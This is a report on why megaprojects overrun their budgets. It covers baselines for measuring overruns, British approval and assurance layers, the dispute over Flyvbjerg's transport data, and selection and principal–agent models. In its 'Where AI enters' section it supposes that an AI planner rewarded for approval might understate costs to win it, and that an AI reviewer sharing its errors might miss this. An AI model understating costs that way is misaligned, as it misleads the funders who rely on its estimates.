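# Why megaprojects run over budget despite oversight, and what that implies for projects run by AI

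## What counts as an overrun, and who is meant to prevent one

A megaproject is a project that costs about a billion US dollars or more and is usually public and politically visible. Examples include high-speed railways, dams, airports, Olympic Games, fighter aircraft and national health computer systems. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, the Oxford management scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2014) treats them as different in kind from ordinary projects, because they take many years, involve public and private parties with conflicting interests and often use non-standard designs. By his count, nine in ten go over budget, even though boards, ministries, reviewers, auditors and parliaments oversee them.

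British officials use the term "mega project" more narrowly. Under HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026), the finance ministry's rules for approving spending, it normally means a project with a whole-life cost above £10 billion. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines spending for the House of Commons, found it surprising in *Governance and decision-making on major projects* (2025) that only three schemes qualified: the HS2 railway, the Sizewell C nuclear power station and the Dreadnought submarines. It noted that the definition leaves out the national programme of new hospitals. In this report, "megaproject", written as one word, has the wider, billion-dollar sense.

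### One tunnel, three overruns

Imagine a rail tunnel under an estuary, with all sums in constant prices. A minister announces it at 1.0 billion, when the design is only a route and a list of options. Some years later, after surveys and an outline design, the government formally decides to build it on an estimate of 1.3 billion. Contractors bid, and the ministry signs at 1.5 billion. During construction, the ground turns out to be wetter than the boreholes indicated, a fire-safety rule changes, and the signalling supplier runs late. The tunnel opens, and its final cost is 1.8 billion.

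A project's cost overrun is its final cost minus its baseline estimate, adjusted for inflation and expressed as a percentage of the baseline. The tunnel has three estimates that could serve as the baseline.

| Baseline | Estimate (billion) | Overrun at a final cost of 1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1.0 | 80 per cent |
| Decision to build | 1.3 | 38 per cent |
| Contract | 1.5 | 20 per cent |

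Estimates can rise like this for legitimate reasons. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) point out in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* that between planning and contract, the options narrow, the designs gain detail, and quantities and unit prices firm up. They still measure from the decision to build, because an estimate made after a decision cannot have informed it. Unless stated otherwise, this report also uses the estimate from the formal decision to build as its baseline, which makes the tunnel's overrun 38 per cent.

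Project managers have reason to dislike this convention. The company in charge of the Great Belt and Øresund crossings in Denmark objected to the overruns that *Megaprojects and Risk* (2003) reported for them. It wanted the baseline to be a later budget, set after politicians had approved design changes, some of them for environmental protection, and after the project companies had taken over. A later baseline is fair for judging the managers, but it doesn't show whether the politicians understood what they were buying. Some researchers prefer the contract price for much the same reason as the company. The choice of baseline has become part of a bad-tempered dispute. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) rejects the methods and conclusions of Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, while *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar, Budzier and colleagues,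 2018) lists the mixing of baselines and price levels among the field's bad practices.

Whether projects count as over budget can depend on the starting point for measuring their costs. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that costs rose by 19.7 per cent on average between the formal decision and the start of construction, then came in 4.5 per cent under during construction. If measured only from the start of construction, these projects would appear to be under budget on average.

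The formal decision can also come too late to be a fair baseline. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli et al., 2010) distinguishes it from the earlier "real decision to build", when the parties have in practice committed themselves. If the minister had promised the tunnel to voters and bought the land when the estimate was 1.0 billion, the fair figure for the overrun would be 80 per cent. Countries also decide at different stages, and a government that decides after receiving bids will record a smaller overrun on the same tunnel than one that decides on an outline design. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) uses such a late baseline, the final business case or final investment decision. It also uses the latest forecasts for three unfinished facilities that were at least 75 per cent complete, which may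 understate the risk.

The Sydney Opera House is the extreme case. Its published budget was 7 million Australian dollars and its final cost 102 million, the record overrun of 1,400 per cent. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, quote the architect's son, Kim Utzon, who maintains that the politicians had published an eighth of the real budget and that the real overrun was therefore only 100 per cent. (Eight times 7 million is 56 million, so something nearer 80 would fit his own numbers.)

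Inflation needs the same care. Suppose prices rose by 22 per cent between the decision and the opening, and all the tunnel's bills fell due at the end. The ministry would pay about 2.2 billion in cash, and a newspaper that compared this with 1.3 billion would report an overrun of 69 per cent. Official practice varies. HM Treasury normally asks for whole-life costs in cash terms, while the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority's yearly report on the largest British projects (NISTA, 2026) switched to real terms in 2026, with a warning that earlier years' figures are not directly comparable.

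A single estimate also stands for a range of possible costs. A P50 budget should be enough in 50 per cent of comparable cases, and a P80 budget in 80 per cent. If the tunnel's 1.3 billion was a true P50 figure, its planners faced an even chance of going over, and one overrun tells us little about their competence or honesty. Overruns in nine projects out of ten are much harder to attribute to chance.

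### Who watches, and who can stop the work

Britain sets out who oversees a public project, and when, mostly in the Treasury's approval rules and in *Managing Public Money* (2025), the Treasury's general rulebook for public spending. The best guide to how oversight works in practice is the National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025), a review by Parliament's auditors of what went wrong and right on the largest schemes.

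| Layer | What it sees | When | Can it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project board | The project's own costs, schedule and risks | Throughout | It can advise ministers to stop |
| Sponsoring ministry | The business case and the project's reports | Throughout | Yes, by its minister's decision |
| Finance ministry | Business cases, with reviewers' findings | At three approval points, plus any it adds later | Yes: it can withhold funding, defer approval or cancel |
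| External assurance | Documents and interviews | Before each approval point, sometimes later | No, though a bad rating can hold up approval |
| Auditors | Any document they reasonably require | Mostly after the money has gone | No |
| Parliament | Departments' yearly spending plans; auditors' reports | Once a year, and at hearings | In principle, by refusing money or legislation |

The three approval points come as the design develops. A strategic outline case sets out why something should be done and narrows the options. An outline business case selects one. The full business case follows procurement and details the commercial, financial and management arrangements, so the Treasury reviews it after bids arrive but before anyone signs a contract. For projects officially classed as mega projects, the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the responsible minister make the final investment decision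 together. The Public Accounts Committee reports that, under the new rules, no delivery money is released until they have done so.

Within the sponsoring ministry, much depends on the accounting officer, normally its most senior official, who answers to Parliament for the money. This officer tests a project for regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. If the project fails any of these tests and cannot be fixed, the officer must ask the minister for a written direction to go ahead. The officer must then obey the direction "without further ado" and send the papers to the auditors and the Public Accounts Committee. Under these rules, a minister who overrules the officer therefore faces some publicity but no other penalty.

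Assurance is the review of a project by people outside its delivery team who report to its funder or owner. In Britain, NISTA, which has been part of the Treasury since 2025, arranges assurance for the largest projects. NISTA's *Gate 3 Review* (2026) describes the review held before a contract is awarded. That review checks that the project is still necessary, affordable and achievable, and that the process for choosing a supplier was sound, but it does not judge the choice itself. NISTA calls the result a snapshot of the project at the time. Reviews for the senior approval panel take 5 to 15 days.

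A Red rating means that a project is not ready to proceed. It triggers a review of the project's plan for fixing its problems, and after another Red, senior officials meet to agree a recovery plan with interim funding. A bad report therefore usually brings more attention and some more money, though some projects are stopped. At the end of March 2026, 34 of the 189 projects in the central portfolio were rated Red, 109 Amber and 29 Green, and the rest were exempt. Of the 42 that had left the portfolio since the previous report, seven had closed early.

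The ratings are also less independent than they look. If a project has had neither active support from NISTA nor an independent review in the past six months, its published rating is the one given by its senior responsible owner, the official in charge of it. NISTA told the Public Accounts Committee in 2025 that it had no ability to look at projects' monthly performance. Since then the central portfolio has shrunk from over 200 projects to about 80, according to NISTA's *Government refocuses major projects to boost delivery of national priorities*. The change is meant to send scarce experts where the risk is greatest, which is reasonable, but departments now manage assurance for the other projects themselves, so the reviewers work for the same department as the people they review.

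The layers of oversight furthest from the site have the widest rights of access but the least precise means of control. Auditors may demand documents and can find that a railway was bad value, but the law bars them from questioning the merits of the policy objective behind it. Parliament approves a department's spending for the year, and one tunnel may be a small part of that.

The gates are meant to keep unready projects out of construction. The National Audit Office found that officials do not always follow the process strictly, that political pressure to announce progress leads to budgets and dates being announced before adequate costing, and that some governance bodies failed to act on assurance findings in time. These findings come from a sample of its own past audits, so they don't show how common these problems are. It also reports a contrary example, in which a 2023 review called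 for an overhaul of the carbon capture programme's governance and the department had dealt with almost all the recommendations by March 2024. Still, overseers have the most power to refuse a project before the contract is signed, when the cost estimate is least reliable. By the time the true cost is clear, much of the money has been spent, which the auditors note makes cancelling less palatable.

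### Why the estimates are too low

Most of the debate about how low estimates arise and get through these checks concerns three explanations. One is optimism bias, an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter times and larger benefits than experience warrants. Psychologists call it the planning fallacy when people are optimistic about their own task despite knowing that similar tasks ran late.

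Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to win approval for a project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues trace it to competition for funds, in which a local government that wants a tunnel gains by making it look cheap to the state government that pays.

The selection effect can cause overruns even without wishful thinking or lies, because projects with accidentally low estimates are the most likely to be approved. Estimators can be right on average across all proposals and still estimate too low on average for the projects that go ahead.

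Reference class forecasting, a remedy proposed repeatedly in the literature, corrects an estimate using the distribution of overruns in comparable finished projects. It is a method for taking the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past projects turned out instead of building a forecast from the plan itself, task by task (the inside view). If half of all comparable tunnels had overrun by more than 30 per cent, the method would raise the estuary tunnel's 1.3 billion to about 1.7 billion for a P50 budget.

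### Where AI enters

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and responds in text. It becomes an agent when it can use tools and act over many steps. Language models, agents and older statistical programs can all do parts of the work described above. An AI planner produces project estimates, schedules or plans. An AI reviewer checks a plan, report or result that someone else produced. In an AI-run project, AI agents do most of the planning, execution and reporting, while people set the goal and control the budget.

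Britain's NISTA already uses a modest AI tool for reviewing projects, an Early Warning System that flags those at risk of turning Red. NISTA finds it most helpful for projects that its staff are not actively monitoring. The system relies on data from departments, including project owners' ratings of their own projects, so it may well fail to flag a troubled project that its owner has rated healthy.

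It is an open question whether AI planners and reviewers would reduce overruns or add to them, and which controls would work on a project that AI agents run. An AI planner could draw on the records of every finished tunnel, and an AI reviewer could check a project every week instead of three times before the contract. But the old explanations for overruns may apply to AI too. A model that has learned from human plans may have learned their optimism, and one whose training rewarded approval may understate costs to get it. Even if the planner were perfectly unbiased, choosing the cheapest of fifty plans would tend to select one that underestimates the cost. A second system may not catch the mistake, because planner and reviewer can have correlated errors, meaning that both tend to make mistakes on the same cases. This is a particular concern if they share a model or training data.

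## Records of finished projects: how often, how far, and why experts disagree

Any AI planner that forecasts overruns will have to learn from records of finished projects. Researchers have argued over those records for two decades, and much of the argument goes back to a 2002 study.

### The 258 transport projects

For *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl spent four years collecting budgets and final accounts for railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. They found cost data on 343 projects and rejected 85. Of these, 27 had figures they couldn't trust, 12 dated from before 1915, when no reliable price index existed, and 46 had overruns calculated before the work was complete. The remaining 258 projects came from 20 countries, opened between 1927 and 1998 and cost about 90 billion dollars at 1995 prices. Where they lacked an estimate from the time of the decision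 to build, they used the nearest one available. This was usually a later estimate, which tends to make an overrun look smaller.

Final cost exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of the projects, and the average overrun was 28 per cent. Overruns varied widely between types of project and even more within each type.

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7 per cent | 38 |
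| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8 per cent | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4 per cent | 30 |

The gap between rail and road overruns is too large to put down to chance. Overruns on bridges and tunnels varied so much that their average could not be statistically distinguished from that of rail or road. Rail overruns also differed by region, averaging 34 per cent in Europe, 41 per cent in North America and 65 per cent in a mixed group of ten developing countries and Japan.

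Few of these projects were megaprojects. The smallest cost 1.5 million dollars, the average cost was about 350 million, and two in three were roads. People who say that nine in ten megaprojects run over budget are often relying on a sample of mostly smaller projects.

The same study also plotted overruns against the year of the decision for 111 projects and against the year of completion for 246, found no significant trend either way, and concluded that forecasters had learned nothing in 70 years. That conclusion is a little strong, because failing to find a trend among 111 projects that differ this much is weak evidence that none exists, and estimators may have got better while the projects got harder. Still, the study's opponents largely agree on this point. In *Toward a Systemic View to Cost Overrun Causation in Infrastructure Projects*, Ahiaga-Dagbui, Love and colleagues find little evidence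 that overruns are getting smaller or rarer.

### Larger databases and extreme overruns

Flyvbjerg's group had expanded its data to 806 projects by 2012 and 2,062 by 2016. Flyvbjerg and colleagues maintain that the 2002 results held across more project types, more countries and a longer period. His database has since grown to over 16,000 projects of many kinds. According to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023), 8.5 per cent of them met their original estimates of cost and time, and 0.5 per cent also met their estimates of benefits.

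Nearly 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *How Big Things Get Done*, a summary in Flyvbjerg's own voice. In the 2002 sample, only 14 per cent did. Both figures can be right, because the databases hold different mixes of projects, but then the "nine in ten" figure for overruns describes transport, and anyone who applies it to every kind of project will expect too many overruns. Far fewer projects meet their targets for budget, schedule and benefits together. Fewer than one in five of the projects that kept to budget also finished on time, and of those that did both, about one in seventeen also delivered the promised benefits.

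A few extreme projects can make an average overrun misleading. If ninety-nine IT projects ran 10 per cent over and one matched the Sydney Opera House's 1,400 per cent, the average overrun would be 24 per cent, which describes none of them. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) found that real IT overruns are similarly skewed and follow a power law, in which the frequency of overruns of size $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the average is infinite, because the rare, huge overruns add too much to it. The paper estimated an $\alpha$ below 2 for part of the tail and concluded that IT project overruns have no finite average.

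This can't be literally true of real projects, since at some point the money runs out and someone cancels the work. (A record of finished projects then omits the cancelled one and its overrun.) But the average overrun in any sample of IT projects still depends heavily on whether the sample includes a disaster, and a larger sample will probably include a worse one. A ministry that sets its reserve by the average overrun of past IT projects can lose many times that reserve on a single project.

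### Benefits, and the case for not knowing the cost

A project that costs more than planned may still be worth having if it delivers more than its planners promised. Suppose the planners of the estuary tunnel forecast benefits worth 2.0 billion and a cost of 1.3 billion, or about 1.50 back for every 1.00 spent. If the final cost is 1.8 billion and the benefits fall a tenth short of the forecast, the tunnel breaks even.

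The economist Albert Hirschman made the best-known case for low estimates in *Development Projects Observed* (1967). He suggested that a "Hiding Hand" conceals a project's difficulties from planners who would never start if they knew about them. Once committed, the planners discover they are more resourceful than they thought, and the project turns out well. If he is right, accurate estimates would stop good projects from starting.

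If Hirschman's Hiding Hand principle holds, benefits should exceed their forecasts by enough to make up for the extra cost. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examined the 2,062 projects, which date from 1927 to 2013 and come from 104 countries. According to ENR's trade-magazine report on the paper, *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, benefits fell short on average, and large average overruns tended to go with large average shortfalls. Flyvbjerg had tested the principle directly on 327 projects in 2016 and rejected it.

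Lavagnon Ika, a project management scholar, then tested 161 projects and found support for Hirschman. Ika asked project supervisors to rate how their projects had gone on a seven-point scale, and counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, object that people remember their own projects kindly, and that even random answers would yield a majority of successes (four in seven, or 57 per cent). Both objections are fair, but their own measure compares actual benefits with forecast ones, so it may miss benefits that nobody forecast, and Hirschman was interested in unforeseen solutions. Ika, Pinto and Love (2022), in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, think both principles help explain how projects behave, and propose a new one.

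A simpler objection to Hirschman is that an understated cost may get a project built in place of a better one. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl had already made this point in 2002 against planners who understate costs "for the public good". Hirschman looked at projects that went ahead, and nobody keeps a record of the bridges or clinics that weren't built because the money went to those projects.

### Dutch and Hong Kong projects

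Some of the records that fit "nine in ten" least well come from papers that Flyvbjerg co-wrote. For *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects*, he and three Dutch-based colleagues tried to include every Dutch transport project finished after 1980 that cost more than about 20 million euros. They identified 161 but dropped about half because the data were missing or invalid. Among the remaining 78, costs rose in 55 per cent and fell in 44 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average was still an overrun of 16.5 per cent, because overruns averaged 41 per cent and underruns only 14. Without the country's first bored tunnel, which ran over by 164 per cent, the average drops to 14.6 per cent.

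The paper shows that costs often rise before construction begins. Of the 37 projects whose phases could be separated, 70 per cent became more expensive before construction, and 62 per cent then came in under their new estimate. Estimates had already grown by 63 per cent on average between the first figure and the formal decision. In 24 other projects, construction began in the same year as the formal decision or earlier, which suggests that the real decision had been made well before the formal one.

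The study also tested whether fraud explained the overruns, since a large bid-rigging scandal exposed in 2000 had led to stricter management. Projects approved before 2000 ran over budget by 18.8 per cent on average, and later ones came in 18 per cent under. But the later group made up only 7 per cent of the sample, and any project approved after 2000 and finished by 2009 was probably quick and simple.

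In Hong Kong, the measured overrun depends almost entirely on the stage from which it is measured. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) examined the 25 most recently completed road projects above 100 million Hong Kong dollars. Such projects pass through three official categories. At Category C, the government's works branch accepts the project in principle. At Category B, the government earmarks resources for it. At Category A, the legislature's Finance Committee approves the estimate and the project can go to tender. The paper treated Category C as the decision to build, because the government rarely abandons a project after that, and compared the results with a benchmark of 863 road projects from 34 countries.

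| Projects | Baseline | Share over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| International roads | Decision to build | 9 in 10 | 20 per cent |
| Hong Kong roads | Category C | 7 in 10 | 11 per cent |
| Hong Kong roads | Category B | 7 in 10 | 6 per cent |
| Hong Kong roads | Category A | 5 in 10 | −1 per cent |

With so few projects, the difference between 11 and 20 per cent is not statistically significant, though the difference in how often projects ran over is significant. Hong Kong did worse on time. Its roads took 58 per cent longer than the Category C forecast, against 38 per cent in the benchmark, though this gap could be chance. They took 8.9 years on average from start to finish, against 5.5 in the benchmark.

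Measured from the legislature's decision to grant the money, Hong Kong's road projects had no overrun on average. Category C is also a defensible choice, because it comes closer to the moment of real commitment. The estimates in the table also leave out contingency, the budget's reserve for surprises. When the authors added it back, they found that some early budgets had been too high. They also found that Hong Kong's estimates had become more accurate over the years, whereas Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found no such learning in their worldwide sample.

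Love, Sing and colleagues (2019), on the other side of the dispute, also studied Hong Kong. In *The cost performance of transportation projects*, they analysed projects worth about 115 billion Hong Kong dollars (14 billion US dollars). They report that 47 per cent deviated from their approved budgets, and that the budgets included both overestimates and underestimates. They take this as a reason to doubt that the planning fallacy explains overruns. If "approved budget" means the figure that the Finance Committee grants, their result is close to the Category A row above, and the two sides found much the same thing but disagree about which row matters.

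### The quarrel over the 2002 study

In 2018, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the conclusions of the 2002 study "akin to being fake news", and fourteen authors replied later that year. The two sides disagree on five points, and neither is right on all of them.

The critics prefer the contract price as the baseline, which suits judging the contractors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues are judging the decision to build, so the two sides are largely answering different questions. The critics do have a small point about overstatement. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues called their baseline "the international standard" for measuring inaccurate estimates, but the reply claims that status only for studies of how well informed decision-makers were.

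The dispute over sampling is harder to settle. The critics object that the 258 projects don't represent all transport projects, that the sample should have had 383, and that its compilers cherry-picked and "piggy-backed" on other people's data. The reply refutes several of these charges. The sample size a survey needs hardly depends on the size of a large population, pooling earlier studies is normal practice, and the critics named no project that had been wrongly left out. The critics had also cited five American highway studies as larger and more reliable. One of them covered only 106 projects, not the 817 the critics reported, all five dealt with jobs averaging between about one and five million dollars, and two had deliberately selected projects with overruns.

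But the reply doesn't resolve the central worry, which is that the sample is unrepresentative. It accepts this, a point already made in 2002, and argues that the true overruns are probably worse, because managers with something to hide don't release their accounts and well-documented projects are likely to be well run. That is plausible, but the only check on it was a comparison with Swedish road projects studied by the national auditor, apparently just eight of them. The sample could also overstate overruns. Figures for 37 projects were collected first-hand, but others came from twelve earlier works. Several of these were by auditors, who may well look hardest at troubled projects, and one was Peter Hall's book *Great Planning Disasters*. Significance tests can't settle this, because they only account for chance in random sampling, and the projects weren't chosen at random.

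The critics' third objection was to the "nine in ten" figure itself, which they called a factoid. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that Love had co-written a study in which 55 of 58 Australian transport projects ran over, even when measured from the contract. They also criticised the critics' main counter-example, a report by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most projects came in close to their announced costs. The Grattan researchers had no early cost data for 68 per cent of their projects and assumed that none of these had overrun early on. They had also deleted 56 of the largest overruns from a set of 542 projects. In the 51 cases they researched by hand, 65 per cent ran over, by 52 per cent on average.

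Flyvbjerg and colleagues then declared that their figure of 86 per cent of projects over budget stood until someone produced data to falsify it. Four of them had already published the Dutch study, which found 55 per cent. That doesn't falsify a worldwide figure, and elsewhere in the reply they accept that countries differ, but it makes the worldwide figure less useful to a Dutch minister. The Dutch paper also lists ten earlier national studies, in which the share of projects over budget ranges from 52 per cent for Norwegian roads to 95 per cent in South Korea. It attributes the differences in average overrun mainly to whether researchers removed inflation, and also to different baselines and small samples.

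### From totals to motives

The remaining two disputes, over scope changes and motives, are about causes. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attribute overruns mostly to complexity and to changes in scope, which mean that the finished project differs from the one the government approved. Los Angeles, for instance, added safer crossings, better pavements and new fences to its Blue Line light railway during the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree that scope grows, but argue that planners know it usually does and still leave the growth out of the estimate, so the root cause is the underestimate, which the added scope only reveals. Promoters sometimes leave it out on purpose and add the costs a slice at a time, which the trade calls salami tactics.

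This works as a criticism of forecasts, since a planner who has seen twenty railways gain extra crossings should allow for some. It works less well for explaining what went wrong on a particular railway, because a total cost figure doesn't separate useful spending from waste. The fences in Los Angeles, for example, may have been worth what they cost.

"Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (2002) argues by elimination that promoters deliberately underestimate costs because it benefits them. If the errors were honest technical mistakes, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and would improve as methods improved. If optimism were the cause, promoters would have learned from experience. The paper found that none of this had happened.

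The argument from symmetry is weaker than it looks, because a cost can triple but can't fall below zero. An honest estimator who names the single most likely cost will therefore be too low more often than too high. A rough calculation can assume that final costs follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative, with the same relative spread as the 2002 sample. The most likely cost would then prove too low in about 62 per cent of projects, and the average overrun would be about 14 per cent. This is close to the Dutch result of 55 and 16.5 per cent, without assuming that estimators lied or were optimistic, but far short of the worldwide sample's 86 and 28 per cent. The worldwide sample therefore needs some further explanation, although the Dutch one may not.

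Flyvbjerg's group has changed its explanation of overruns. In 2002 he and his co-authors rejected optimism as a primary cause. By 2018 he and a larger group named optimism and misrepresentation together as the root of the problem. They also denied ever having presented the two as alternatives, although the 2002 paper was subtitled "Error or Lie?". The statistical pattern was the same both times. The case for deception rests mainly on interviews with planners, some of whom admitted to adjusting their figures.

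One pattern in the totals hints at incentives. Rail projects run over budget by twice as much as road projects, and American cities compete for rail grants, whereas states receive most of their highway money by formula. "Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects" (2002) treats this explanation as speculation, rightly, because railways are also harder to build than roads.

The Dutch authors list four possible reasons for the rise in costs before construction, all of which fit their data: better information, a switch from indicative to binding estimates, optimism, and deliberate understatement. Other researchers have explained similar records without deliberate understatement. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* describes a study of Dutch and Finnish projects by the economists Nijkamp and Ubbels, who found that costs were underestimated by up to 20 per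 cent and blamed price rises, incomplete estimates and changes to the projects.

Different causes of overruns need different remedies. A better forecast helps a planner who is honestly too optimistic, but not one who already knows the real cost and has reasons not to report it. The selection effect could produce similar records even if every planner were honest and unbiased.

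## Economic models: how overruns arise from selection and incentives

Suppose a ministry can afford one of ten projects, each of which would actually cost 100. Its estimators are honest, and their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The ministry builds the project with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate is about 69 and the project runs over by about 45 per cent. The ministry avoids an overrun only if all ten estimates are at least 100, a one in 1,024 chance.

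In this example, none of the estimators was optimistic or dishonest. The nine rejected estimates average about 103, which is slightly too high, but nobody finds that out because those projects are never built.

### Selection without bias

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that people who take estimates at face value and pick the option that looks best should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. The effect is weaker when the options really differ, because the one that looks best is then more likely to be the best. With three equally good options, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error. The average shortfall drops to 0.54 if the options are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. Those last two figures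 are corrections from Smith and Winkler (2007). The 2006 paper reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, and so understated the curse when options differ.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, used the same idea to challenge Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would scatter evenly around zero. They write $X$ for a project's true payoff and $Y$ for its forecast payoff, which depends on $X$ and on random noise. Forecasts are unbiased across all candidates, so $E(Y-X)=0$. A project is more likely to go ahead the further $Y$ is above a cutoff $c$, though other considerations may also affect the choice. They prove from this that $E(Y-X)$ is above zero among the projects that go ahead, however the noise is distributed and however loosely decision-makers follow the forecasts, as long as the forecasts have some influence.

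Eliasson and Fosgerau also show that a stricter cutoff makes the bias worse. If the ministry approves every project with an estimate below 100, the approved estimates average 84 and the overruns average 19 per cent. If it approves only estimates below 80, the approved estimates average about 70 and the average overrun rises to 44 per cent. They also prove that the chosen projects have higher true payoffs on average than projects picked at random, so selecting by forecast is still worthwhile.

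To see how large the bias could be, they took the 461 road and rail schemes shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan and treated the official costs and benefits as the true values. They then added random errors and picked the 100 schemes with the highest apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 per cent produced average cost overruns of about 15 per cent, and a standard deviation of 50 per cent produced overruns of about 30 per cent. Overruns grew when more schemes competed for each place. When they copied the list until it had 4,610 candidates and chose one in ten, with errors of 40 per cent, costs overran by almost 40 per cent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, so selection alone could produce overruns of that size.

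Whether selection explains the recorded overruns depends on how noisy real estimates are, and the simulations only assume a level of noise. The 2002 sample allows a rough check. Its road overruns had a standard deviation of 30 points, which corresponds to an average overrun of about 15 per cent in the Swedish simulation. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl recorded 20 per cent. For rail, the standard deviation was 38 points, which corresponds to an average overrun of about 20 per cent, and the recorded average was 45 per cent. By this estimate, selection could account for most of the road overrun but less than half of the rail overrun. The comparison is loose because the spread of overruns among finished projects isn't the same as the noise in all estimates, and fiercer competition for rail money would raise the overrun predicted for rail. Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's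 argument but "cannot refute his conclusion".

The selection model also limits what a much-cited result shows. Flyvbjerg and Bester tested whether cost and benefit estimates are unbiased and rejected the idea with overwhelming statistical significance. But only finished projects have a final cost to compare with the estimate, and under the selection model their estimates would be biased as well. The test therefore can't show whether the estimates were biased before anyone chose among them.

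### Fixing the budget and fixing the choice

Raising every estimate by 45 per cent corrects the ministry's budget, because an estimate of 69 becomes 100. It doesn't change the ranking, so the ministry still builds the same project. This does no harm if all ten projects cost the same. But suppose one project really costs 90 and is estimated at 95, while another really costs 110 and is estimated at 85. The ministry picks the second, more expensive project both before the increase (85 against 95) and after it (123 against 138). An increase improves the choice only when it differs between classes of project, as when a funder adds more to railways than to roads.

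Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which statisticians call hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that its author and colleagues used the same approach in a 2007 paper. The method pulls each estimate towards the average of comparable projects, and pulls the noisier ones further. Suppose comparable projects cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. One candidate has an estimate of 70 based on a sketch, with a typical error of 40. Another has an estimate of 80 based on a full survey, with a typical error of 10. The method gives the sketch a weight of one fifth and the survey four fifths, so the corrected estimates are 94 and 84, and the ministry switches to the second project. (A second, independent estimate of the winner would help too, a case that the section on AI reviewers works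 through.)

The correction depends on an honest account of how reliable each estimate is, but the person who knows this best is usually the one seeking the funding.

### When the promoter knows more than the funder

Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another but knows more and wants something different. The local government that wants the state to pay for its tunnel is one example. In their 2009 paper on delusion and deception, Flyvbjerg and colleagues identify others on the same project. Taxpayers rely on the state government, and the local government relies on consultants and builders.

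A promoter can sometimes do better by shading an estimate, meaning reporting a cost lower than the one it expects. Suppose approval is worth 50 to the promoter, and shading raises the chance of approval from 0.6 to 0.9. A promoter caught shading after approval loses 40. An honest estimate has an expected value of $0.6 \times 50 = 30$. If $q$ is the chance of being caught after approval, shading has an expected value of $0.9 \times (50 - 40q)$. The promoter therefore does better by shading when $q$ is below about 0.42.

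The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If approval is worth more than 120, the promoter gains from shading even when certain to be caught. The same is true if approval is still worth 50 but the penalty falls below about 17. Penalties tend to shrink with time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the usual span from the start of planning to the start of operations at 10 to 15 years, compared with an election term of four, so the politician who announced the low figure has often left office by the time anyone can check it.

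Checking before approval works better and needs no penalty. If the funder spots one shaded estimate in three and refuses those projects, a shaded estimate's chance of approval drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the promoter gains nothing by shading. But the funder needs its own information to spot them. A reviewer who relies on the promoter's quantities and ground surveys can check the arithmetic but will seldom notice that the ground is worse than the promoter admits. If such a review leaves a 10 per cent chance of being caught after approval, shading is worth about 41 to the promoter, while honesty is still worth 30.

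*Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) models the funder's side as well. A government invites bids for a road. Some bidders can build it for the low price and others can't, and only the bidder knows which kind it is. In the model the government pays for the overrun, so every bidder gains from winning. If the government accepts low bids and rejects high ones, both kinds of bidder will bid low, and the government can't tell from the bids who can build the road for that price.

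Even a government that understands this may accept the low bid. Suppose the road is worth 150, the low bid is 100, an unable bidder would overrun by 40, and half the bidders are unable. The government expects to pay 120 for something worth 150, so it goes ahead, knowing that half of such roads will overrun but not which half. The overruns here are a predictable cost of buying from bidders who know more than the government does. The paper's two remedies are an accountability structure, which can penalize bidders for false low bids, and benchmarking, which the government can use to work out what a low price ought to be.

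In the game, the bid is final, but real contracts let builders charge extra for later additions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a "winner's blessing", in which the bidder who most understates the cost wins the contract, then recovers the money by overcharging for additions that experienced builders know will come.

### Why finding out late changes little

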